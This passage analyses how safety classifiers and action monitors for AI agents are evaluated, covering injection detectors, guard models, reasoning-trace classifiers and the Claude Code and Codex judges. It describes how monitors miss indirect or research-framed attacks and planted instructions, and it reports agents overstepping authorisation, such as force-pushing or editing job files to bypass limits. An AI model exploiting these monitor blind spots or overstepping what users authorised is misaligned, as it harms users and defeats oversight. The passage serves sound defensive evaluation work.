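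The detector uses a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to read the prompt and a logistic regression classifier to turn the model's last-layer activations into a score. Fomin evaluated it on about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Its AUC for telling malicious prompts from benign ones was 0.996 with ordinary shuffled splits and 0.912 with LODO, a difference of 8.4 points. This means it ranked 0.4% of malicious-benign pairs in the wrong order with shuffled splits and 8.8% with LODO. With three other language models in place of Llama, the difference in AUC was 8.0, 15.4 and 16.5 points.

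Some of this difference may come from pooling. A dataset with only malicious prompts has no AUC of its own, so the LODO figure combines scores from 17 separately trained classifiers. If one classifier scores everything higher than the rest do, the pooled AUC falls even if each classifier ranks its own test prompts well. The best threshold did vary, from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. This variation would also be a problem for an operator who has to choose a single threshold, but it's a different problem from failing to recognise attacks.

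Accuracy on individual datasets doesn't depend on pooling. Six of the datasets came with an official test split, which allows a comparison between unseen items from a familiar source and a wholly unfamiliar source:

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, familiar source | Accuracy, source held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
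| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

On Enron, which consists of ordinary office emails, the detector's false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. On Mosscap, the share of attacks it missed rose from 0.5% to 20.6%. The gap for Deepset could be due to chance, because its official test split has only 116 prompts and the 95% interval for the 80.2% figure runs from 72% to 86%. The two accuracy columns also come from different samples of each dataset, so small differences between them don't mean much.

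Even the LODO scores may be too high. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them benign. When one dataset is held out, copies of its prompts in other datasets stay in the training data, so LODO doesn't eliminate this leak, contrary to what Fomin argues. The leak may have contributed to the near-perfect results on benign datasets such as Dolly (99.6%). For the three other language models, Fomin also chose which layer to read by comparing LODO results, which makes the held-out datasets part of the development data.

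### A detector that learns the source

An ordinary split can favor the wrong rule, as an invented example of agent actions shows. Source A has 1,000 attacks that researchers ran in a test environment, so every path begins with `/sandbox/`. Source B has 1,000 harmless commands from developers' logs, none with such a path. A developer considers two rules. The path rule flags any action with a path in `/sandbox/`. The destination rule flags any action that sends data to an unapproved address. It catches 80% of attacks in every source and wrongly flags 10% of harmless actions.

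| Test | Path rule | Destination rule |
|---|---|---|
| 200 unseen attacks from A and 200 unseen harmless actions from B | 400 correct (100%) | 340 correct (85%) |
| Source C: 200 attacks and 200 harmless actions on office machines | 200 correct (50%) | 340 correct (85%) |
| Source D: 400 harmless test runs in the sandbox | 0 correct (0%) | 360 correct (90%) |

A learner that picks the single rule with the fewest errors on A and B will choose the path rule, and the ordinary test will confirm the choice. But the path rule lets every attack through on source C and blocks all the legitimate work on source D.

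The developer couldn't have found this by rotating A and B, because setting either aside leaves training data with only one label. Rotation needs several sources of each class, or sources that contain both classes. Adding a source can also remove the shortcut. If the developer trains on A, B and D, the path rule gets 2,000 of the 2,400 actions right and the destination rule gets 2,060, so training now favors the destination rule. The 400 harmless runs from the sandbox act as benign twins for the attacks in A.

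Six of the 17 datasets in Fomin's results are entirely malicious and five entirely benign. All 10,114 Mosscap prompts come with the same instruction to guard a secret password, so a detector could flag them from that instruction alone, regardless of what the attacker wrote.

### Which features the detectors used

The sources are easy to recognise. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, against 5.6% for random guessing among the 18 datasets. This shows that a detector could use the source, but doesn't show that it did.

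To find out, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a language model's internal numbers as a long list of features. Only a few dozen of the 131,072 features are active at any one point in a prompt, and ideally each stands for one concept, such as role play. A detector trained on these features gives each feature j a weight, w_j. Fomin retrained the detector without each dataset i in turn and recorded the new weight, w_j^(−i). The retention of a feature is the smallest share of its weight that survives any of these removals:

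r_j = min over i of (w_j^(−i) / w_j).

A feature with a retention of 1 loses no weight, whichever dataset is held out. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when Jayavibhav was held out. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5, which applied to 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%). The share would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7. Eleven of the 14 shortcuts depended on three datasets that contain only malicious examples, and six of those eleven depended on Mosscap.

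A feature can also have low retention because it detects a real threat that is concentrated in one source. Mosscap contains nearly all the benchmark's attempts to extract a password, so a feature that detected requests for secrets, which a good detector needs, would lose weight if Mosscap were missing. The measure identifies features that depend on one source, but it can't distinguish those that detect the source's formatting from those that detect a real threat.

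Removing all 14 shortcuts only changed the average AUC from 0.867 to 0.866, so Fomin doesn't claim that they cause the gap. The detector could evidently use other features in their place. However, the average covers only the datasets with both labels, so the experiment can't show how the removal affected results on Mosscap.

Another experiment removed the 16 directions in the model's internal representations that best identified the dataset. Accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points overall, while removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. Accuracy rose by 21 points on LLMail, a set of emails with hidden instructions, and fell by 34 points on InjecAgent, which hides them in tool outputs. Removing only formatting information should not have lowered overall accuracy, so information about the source and the threat appears to overlap. That would explain why seven standard remedies,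 such as giving small datasets more weight, had little effect, changing overall accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

Single-label datasets don't fully explain the gaps either. Half of Jayavibhav is malicious, so a detector can't infer the label from recognising the dataset, yet it had the largest gap in the table. Its malicious and benign examples may differ in some way that doesn't hold in other datasets. It may also define "malicious" differently, in which case part of the gap is concept shift, and no detector could close that part without knowing the dataset's labelling rules.

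Fomin works for Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents. This matters more for the comparison with other detectors than for the gap, which makes Fomin's own detector look worse. On instructions hidden in emails, code and tables, Fomin's detector caught 66.7% of attacks at its default threshold, while an LLM judge built on the same Llama model caught 7.1%. But the judge's result depends heavily on its prompt. In a smaller test with four prompts, it caught between 11% and 93% of attacks and flagged between 0.5% and 18.9% of benign inputs. When the prompt included three examples, Fomin's detector had a much smaller but still clear lead, catching 68.2% of attacks against the judge's 46.0% at about the same false-positive rate.

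### Ten guard models and 145 new prompts

Outsiders can't use rotation on a guard model if they don't have its training data. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of safety in reasoning models, lists the training data of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard as 1.19 million in-house samples. Outsiders can't retrain the model with part of that data left out or run an n-gram check on the data, but they can still write new test items.

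Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, did this for ten guard models that check users' prompts. Of the 1,445 prompts, 1,300 came from public datasets and 145 were new. Of the new prompts, 135 should be refused and 10 allowed. Young says the study's authors wrote them, though the paper has only one author. The labels came from "expert annotation" with a kappa of 0.89, but Young doesn't identify the experts or say how many there were.

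Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, 85.3%, but got only 33.8% of the new prompts right. Young gives the gap as 57.2 points, although 85.3 − 33.8 is 51.5. The larger figure compares the new prompts with the public ones alone, on which Qwen3Guard scored 91.0%. This is the better comparison, because the overall score already includes the new prompts:

(1,300 × 0.910 + 145 × 0.338) / 1,445 = 85.3%.

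Young gives separate scores for nine of the ten models. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published percentages. The share of harmful new prompts is a range because it's unclear how many of the 10 benign new prompts each model got right.

| Model | Public prompts (rank) | New prompts (rank) | Gap in points | Harmful new prompts caught | Benign prompts judged wrongly, whole set |
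|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% (1) | 33.8% (5) | 57.2 | 29–36% | 9% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% (2) | 41.5% (4) | 45.6 | 37–44% | 8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% (3) | 46.9% (3) | 37.9 | 43–50% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% (4) | 27.6% (7) | 38.6 | 22–30% | 6% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% (5) | 24.1% (9) | 40.6 | 19–26% | 10% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% (6) | 51.0% (1) | 9.9 | 47–55% | 36% |
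| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% (7) | 29.7% (6) | 27.8 | 24–32% | 4% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% (8) | 49.7% (2) | 6.5 | 46–53% | 34% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% (9) | 24.8% (8) | 26.2 | 19–27% | 3% |

The ranking changes a lot on the new prompts. LlamaGuard-3-1B goes from sixth to first, and Qwen3Guard from first to fifth. But the top three models got 74, 72 and 68 of the 145 new prompts right, so their order could easily be chance.

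The mix of labels accounts for much of the gap in some models. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are benign, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones, so a classifier that allowed everything would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, a gap of 32 points. LlamaGuard-3-8B comes close to this. It caught 21–22% of the harmful public prompts and 19–27% of the harmful new ones, so its gap of 26.2 points is almost entirely due to the mix. Qwen3Guard did get worse at detecting harmful prompts, catching about 90% of the public ones but only about a third of the new ones.

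A model can have a small gap and still be weak. A coin toss would get about 50% on both sets, with no gap. Young suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and LlamaGuard-3-1B may be better choices than Qwen3Guard where operators expect new attacks, but each misclassified more than a third of the benign prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B caught nearly as many of the harmful new prompts and misclassified 12% of the benign ones. On these figures it looks like the better choice, despite a gap of 37.9 points.

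Some errors were responses that gave no verdict. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B classified 49.9% of all harmful prompts correctly and explicitly allowed 12.5%. The remaining 38% presumably had no readable verdict, and Young found that the model sometimes carried out a request instead of judging it. An operator who blocked every prompt without a readable verdict would have stopped far more of the harmful ones than the model's accuracy suggests.

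### New, or merely disguised?

Young thinks the guard models may have seen the public prompts in training. But the new prompts, besides being unpublished, also differ from the public ones in how they make requests. Many present a request as research or company business, such as a question from a "penetration testing team" about getting round a login check. The models were wrong on 77–97% of the prompts in the five categories that use this indirect approach.

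Those categories contain 105 of the 145 new prompts. The other 40 include direct requests for harm and open attempts to override the model's instructions. On average, the nine models got 53 of the 145 right. The published error rates imply that they got only about 16 right in the five indirect categories, so they must have got around 37 of the other 40 right. If the error rates don't cover the same nine models, that 37 could be nearer 30. Both groups were equally new, so memorised benchmarks can't explain why the models did so much worse on the indirect prompts.

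The labels may explain some of the errors. One prompt in the "boundary" category asks which household chemicals should never be mixed, and another asks how lockpicking works, for a locksmith's apprenticeship. If these are labelled for refusal, as the category's error rates imply, a guard model that allows sensible safety advice is counted as missing an attack. With 135 labels of one kind and 10 of the other, the high kappa corresponds to about two disagreements in 145. Independent annotators would probably have disagreed more often about prompts like these, so the high kappa may mean that the experts knew which prompts Young intended as attacks.

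### A test that the organisers kept hidden

In a shared task, organisers publish training and validation data, withhold the test labels and score the predictions teams submit. PAN's *Reasoning Trajectory Detection 2026* (2026) describes one in which seven teams classified the written reasoning of language models as safe or unsafe. Each item contained a user's request, the model's step-by-step reasoning and its final answer. There were 6,079 items for training, 2,200 for validation and 2,832 for the test, and people labelled the test items.

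Scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. With this test set's mix of labels, tossing a coin would score about 0.50, and labeling everything unsafe would score about 0.35.

Condrey (2026), in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, gives both validation and test scores for four of one team's approaches:

| Approach | Validation | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa, a fine-tuned multilingual language model | 0.834 | 0.448 |
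| Word statistics with logistic regression | 0.793 | 0.500 |
| Search for phrases of refusal | 0.624 | 0.350 |
| 28 measured features of the text | 0.502 | 0.362 |

XLM-RoBERTa, the best model in validation, did worse than chance on the test. It still had the second-highest test score of the four, and the two approaches that led in validation also led on the test. The table therefore contradicts Condrey's claims that XLM-RoBERTa had the lowest test score and that validation and test scores were inversely related. Validation badly overstated how well the approaches would do, but it was still somewhat useful for choosing between them.

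The test data differed from the training data in several ways at once. According to Condrey, the training traces averaged 40–56 steps and were all in one language, whereas the test traces averaged five steps and covered more than 15 languages. The share of traces labeled safe also fell, from 85% in training to 45% in the test. The scores don't show which of these changes hurt performance most.

Other teams had the same problem. PAN's organisers report that strong validation scores often dropped on the hidden test, and that thresholds tuned on the validation data didn't always transfer. Two other teams used versions of XLM-RoBERTa, and neither beat the organisers' baseline of 0.57. The winning team scored 0.75 with existing guard models, including Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard.

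Condrey's final system reached 0.660, third of the seven. It relied mainly on two simpler questions, whether the user's request was harmful and whether the trace contained a refusal. It used a language model to answer the first and more than 100 text patterns in 22 languages to answer the second. It flagged a trace as unsafe if the request was harmful and it found no refusal. Further prompts to language models could add flags but not remove them. Neither question depends much on the length of the trace, which probably helped. But the system would miss a trace in which harmful reasoning follows a harmless request.

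The test was also only partly hidden. PAN released the inputs on 30 March, more than seven weeks before the predictions were due, and withheld only the labels. Teams could see that the new traces were short and multilingual, and adapt to that. Condrey's team did study the test inputs for the other half of the task, counting how often its features occurred in them. This is legitimate, and a company can study its own unlabelled traffic in the same way. But it means the 0.660 measures how well a team adapted to a change it could see, not how well an unprepared classifier would perform.

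PAN also scored how well the systems located the unsafe steps within a trace, but a good rank on this score can be misleading. Condrey's system came second of seven by copying its verdict on the whole trace to every step. Condrey points this out and does not claim that the system can find unsafe steps.

### What each design can show

Rotation's main advantage is that it produces many results. On the six entirely malicious datasets, Fomin's detector caught 73% of attacks on average, but 43% on HarmBench and 99% on InjecAgent. Testing it on only one dataset could have made it look poor or excellent. A set of fresh items gives only one such result, whether it's Young's 145 prompts or the 189 actions on which AgentTrust's rules fell to 48%. Such a test can show that a classifier fails somewhere new, but one good score is weak evidence that it will succeed on the next source.

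The average from a rotation measures transfer between sources the researcher already has. These sources may be closely related. HarmBench and AdvBench both consist of direct requests for harm, and when one is held out, the other stays in the training data. When Fomin held out both, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Results for one detector also may not apply to another. The detector built on the smallest language model, Qwen 3.5 2B, caught none of the InjecAgent attacks.

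Fresh items can cover threats that no existing dataset contains, and testers can use them on models they can't retrain. But the author decides what counts as new, and Young acknowledges a possible bias towards attacks that the author expected to succeed. A hidden test doesn't remove this bias, because the organisers choose the items, but it stops developers from patching individual failures the way Yang did with AgentTrust's 630 scenarios. That protection ends when the organisers release the labels, and the test can then only serve as development data for the next classifier.

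None of these three studies tested actions. Rotation would work in much the same way for a trained action classifier, with each company's logs or each public benchmark as one source. It's harder with a rule set, because a person who has read all the sources can't forget one before writing the rules again. Either a different person would have to write each version, or one person would have to write the rules source by source and record the score on each new source before reading it. An LLM judge needs no training, but somebody chooses its prompt, and in Fomin's test that choice moved the detection rate from 11% to 93%. Testers should therefore choose the judge's prompt again in every round, using only the sources that aren't held out.

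## Real traffic: what deployed classifiers show that curated tests do not

Dangerous actions make up a far larger share of test sets than of ordinary work. In AgentTrust's external corpus, 87 of the 145 actions labelled allow or block were dangerous. For an agent that mostly edits files and runs tests, the share may be one in a thousand or lower. When this share, called the base rate, is low, even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms.

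### What an alarm is worth

Precision is the share of alarms that are right. With π for the base rate,

precision = π(1 − false-negative rate) / [π(1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − π) · false-positive rate].

On the external corpus, Opus 4.8 missed 4.6% of dangerous actions and flagged 1.7% of benign ones. Leaving out the warn actions, 83 of its 84 alarms were right. Suppose it kept those error rates on 100,000 real actions, of which 100 were dangerous. It would catch about 95 dangerous actions and flag about 1,698 benign ones, so only 5.3% of its alarms would be right. If 10,000 of the actions were dangerous instead, it would raise 9,540 correct alarms and 1,530 false ones, so 86% would be right.

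The 5.3% precision estimate is very uncertain because the 1.7% false-positive rate comes from one false alarm on 58 benign actions. The rate's 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.3% to 9.1%, which puts precision between 1% and 24%. Many of the 58 actions were chosen to look harmful, and ordinary traffic is probably easier to classify. For half the alarms to be correct at this base rate, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1%, and confirming that would take about 4,000 benign actions without a false alarm.

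How much low precision matters depends on the work each false alarm creates. Anthropic reports that a false alarm in Claude Code usually leads to one retry, because the agent finds another way to do the task. A security team that had to investigate about 18 false alarms for every correct one would probably stop reading the alarms carefully.

### 610 flagged sessions

Snowflake, a company that sells cloud data software, has built a detector that reads whole agent sessions instead of single actions. It looks for users who direct an agent towards cyber misuse. Snowflake reviewed 610 internal sessions that the detector had flagged:

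| Result of the review | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 |
| Candidate detection | 2 |
| More context needed | 26 |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 |

Snowflake, the vendor, reports that only 3.4% of the detector's flags were confirmed, and that the share would reach 8% if every open case turned out to be real. It doesn't present these figures as the detector's accuracy in production, because the detector selected the sessions.

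Most of the flagged sessions were real examples of harmless work that resembled an attack, such as defensive security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. Snowflake found that neither the technique used nor the model's confidence could replace context, such as whether the person was authorised.

The review doesn't measure how many dangerous sessions the detector missed, so the table would look the same whether it caught 21 of 21 or 21 of 2,100.

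Snowflake has also published results for a two-stage detector with almost the same name. Snowflake ran it on about 12,000 agent trajectories from a control group of engineering staff, and it flagged three people. Two were doing ordinary development work. The third case was a real failure, in which an agent ended a process for every user of a cloud workspace. If Snowflake had labelled the whole control group benign, this correct detection would have counted as a false alarm.

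In that trial, three language models also reread every trace, including those the detector had passed, and people reviewed the cases where the models disagreed. This could have produced an estimate of how many dangerous traces the detector missed, but Snowflake doesn't publish one. People would not have reviewed a trace if all three models had overlooked the danger in it.

### The classifier in Claude Code

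Anthropic tested its judge for Claude Code on three sets of actions. The judge's second stage can overturn the first stage's false alarms, but it can also allow dangerous actions that the first stage flagged.

| Test set | Size | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | benign calls flagged | 8.5% | 0.4% |
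| Real overeager actions, which went beyond what the user had authorised | 52 | dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send private data out | 1,000 | dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the full system's rates on real actions would give a precision of 17%, compared with 1% for the first stage alone.

The miss rate was 17% on the real dangerous actions (nine of 52, with an interval of 9–30%), three times the rate on the synthetic ones (interval 4–7%). Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, even with so few real actions, because the intervals don't overlap.

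The synthetic actions all try to move data somewhere it shouldn't go, whereas the real ones are often a problem because the user hadn't agreed to them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite the history of shared code. Someone generating attempts at data theft has no reason to include requests that give only partial permission.

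The 52 actions also come only from sessions in which an employee denied the action or it was flagged afterwards, so they leave out dangers that nobody noticed, and there may be many of these. Anthropic later had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than employees, but the result suggests that users' refusals are a poor way to find dangerous actions. If the unnoticed actions are also harder for the classifier to catch, its true miss rate is higher than 17%.

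The 17% isn't a held-out score either. Anthropic used its "real overeagerness testset", apparently the same 52 actions, to tune the first stage and to compare different inputs for the classifier.

The 0.4% figure has a different weakness, because Anthropic doesn't say how it labelled the 10,000 calls. If it assumed they were all benign, some of the roughly 40 flags may have been correct, as with Snowflake's control group. Anthropic would also not have counted any dangerous calls that the classifier allowed.

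An independent test produced much higher error rates. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests, many of them vague, such as cancelling a user's stale jobs on a shared cluster. The cluster also held similar jobs that the agent wasn't allowed to cancel. Of the agent's 142 dangerous actions, 115 (81%) went ahead. A language model labelled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

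The classifier never checked 51 of the 115 dangerous actions that got through, because they were edits to files inside the project folder, which Claude Code allows without running the classifier. For example, when the agent couldn't find the command for cancelling a job, it could edit the file that listed the jobs. Of the 91 dangerous actions that the classifier did check, it missed 64 (70%). It also flagged 22 of 69 benign actions (32%).

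Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to a different workload. This is reasonable, since they designed their requests to fall near the limits of the user's permission, but they wrongly describe Anthropic's 17% as a result on production traffic. A constructed test can evidently be easier than real dangerous actions, as Anthropic's synthetic set was, or much harder, so neither 5.7% nor 81% is a forecast for ordinary use.

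OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar judge for actions outside its sandbox. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that the judge approved 99.1% of such requests in real internal traffic. That measures how rarely it interrupts work, and a judge that approved everything would score 100%. To measure misses, they used synthetic cases, because their traffic contained too few dangerous actions. The judge denied 90.3% of the overeager actions and 99.3% of those caused by planted instructions. The second figure covers only three categories of attack and falls to 90.2% if deletions and data tampering are included. They say this is mainly because the judge rated the missed cases as not serious enough to deny.

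### Reading what the classifier allowed

To estimate misses in real traffic, someone has to read actions that the classifier allowed. The share of these that are dangerous is

π · false-negative rate / [π · false-negative rate + (1 − π)(1 − false-positive rate)].

With Opus 4.8's error rates, simple random sampling would require this much reading:

| Base rate | Allowed actions per miss | To have a 95% chance of finding a miss | To expect five misses |
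|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 193 | about 580 | about 970 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 21,349 | about 64,000 | about 107,000 |

At 30 seconds each, reviewing 107,000 actions would take almost 900 hours, and finding five misses would still give only a rough estimate of how common they are. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019), which describes how YouTube measures rule-breaking videos, gives roughly 100 positive examples as the number needed for a relative error of no more than 20%. Finding that many here would mean reading about two million allowed actions.

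Weighted sampling reduces the work by concentrating on actions with borderline scores:

1. Log every action, including those that bypass the classifier, and treat the ones without a score as a separate group.
2. Give each action i a known chance q_i of entering the sample. Make it higher for borderline scores but never zero.
3. Mix in some flagged actions, and have annotators label everything without seeing scores or verdicts.
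4. Count each miss found as 1/q_i misses, so that an action with a 1-in-5 chance of selection counts as five.

The estimated false-negative rate is then

estimated misses / (estimated misses + dangerous actions caught).

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily system of this kind at Pinterest. The system adds a small constant to every item's weight so that even the lowest-scoring items can be selected.

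If 1 in 1,000 actions is dangerous, then in a million actions the classifier catches 954 dangerous ones and misses 46. In an invented split, 30 of the misses are among 10,000 allowed actions with borderline scores, and 16 are among the other 972,000 or so, which have low scores. Reviewers who read 2,000 actions from each group should find about six misses, probably all borderline. If they instead read a simple random sample of 4,000 allowed actions, they would usually find none.

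The six misses count as 30 after weighting, which gives an estimated miss rate of about 3%. But finding no dangerous actions among 2,000 low-scoring ones is consistent with nearly 1,500 misses in that group, so the true rate could be as high as about 60%. If one of the 2,000 had been dangerous, it would have counted as 486 misses. Weighted sampling finds examples efficiently, but it can leave the developer knowing little about the dangerous actions to which the classifier gives low scores.

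Liu shows that, for a precise estimate, the sampling rate should increase only with the square root of the share of bad items at each score. In this example, borderline actions are about 180 times as likely to be dangerous as low-scoring ones, so the developer should sample them 13 or 14 times as heavily. The developer sampled them 97 times as heavily, which is better for collecting failures to learn from than for measuring how common they are. Liu also recommends drawing a fixed share of the sample, typically 10–50%, at random without weighting, because bad actors may learn to produce items with low scores.

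Annotators' errors become important when misses are this rare. If 1 in 1,000 actions is dangerous, an annotator who wrongly calls 1 in 1,000 harmless actions dangerous would report about 21 false misses for each real one. A second annotator should therefore check every reported miss, which takes little work because there are few of them.

Human annotators also miss more positives when positives are scarce, as Epping and Caplin (2026) describe in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. One of their remedies is to change how often positives appear among the practice items that annotators get feedback on. For agent actions, this could mean mixing in known dangerous actions and excluding them from the estimate.

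A language model could do much of the labelling. Dobi and colleagues report that using one at Pinterest cut the cost more than tenfold. They check its labels against the majority vote of three people. With agent actions, however, the model might make the same mistakes as the judge it's checking, so people should also label a random sample of the actions it marks as harmless.

### Threats that haven't happened yet

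Even a perfect review of last month's actions can't measure how a classifier handles an attack that wasn't among them. An agent may gain access to a payment system tomorrow, or an attacker may discover a new way to export a database. Traffic from a developer's own employees may also contain few of the attacks that customers will face.

Testers can partly fill this gap by inserting synthetic attacks into real sessions. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research do this with records of real coding work. Apollo shared some successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on held-out attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the held-out attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Its miss rate across the shared and held-out attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against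 reading the 7% as a miss rate for real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses.
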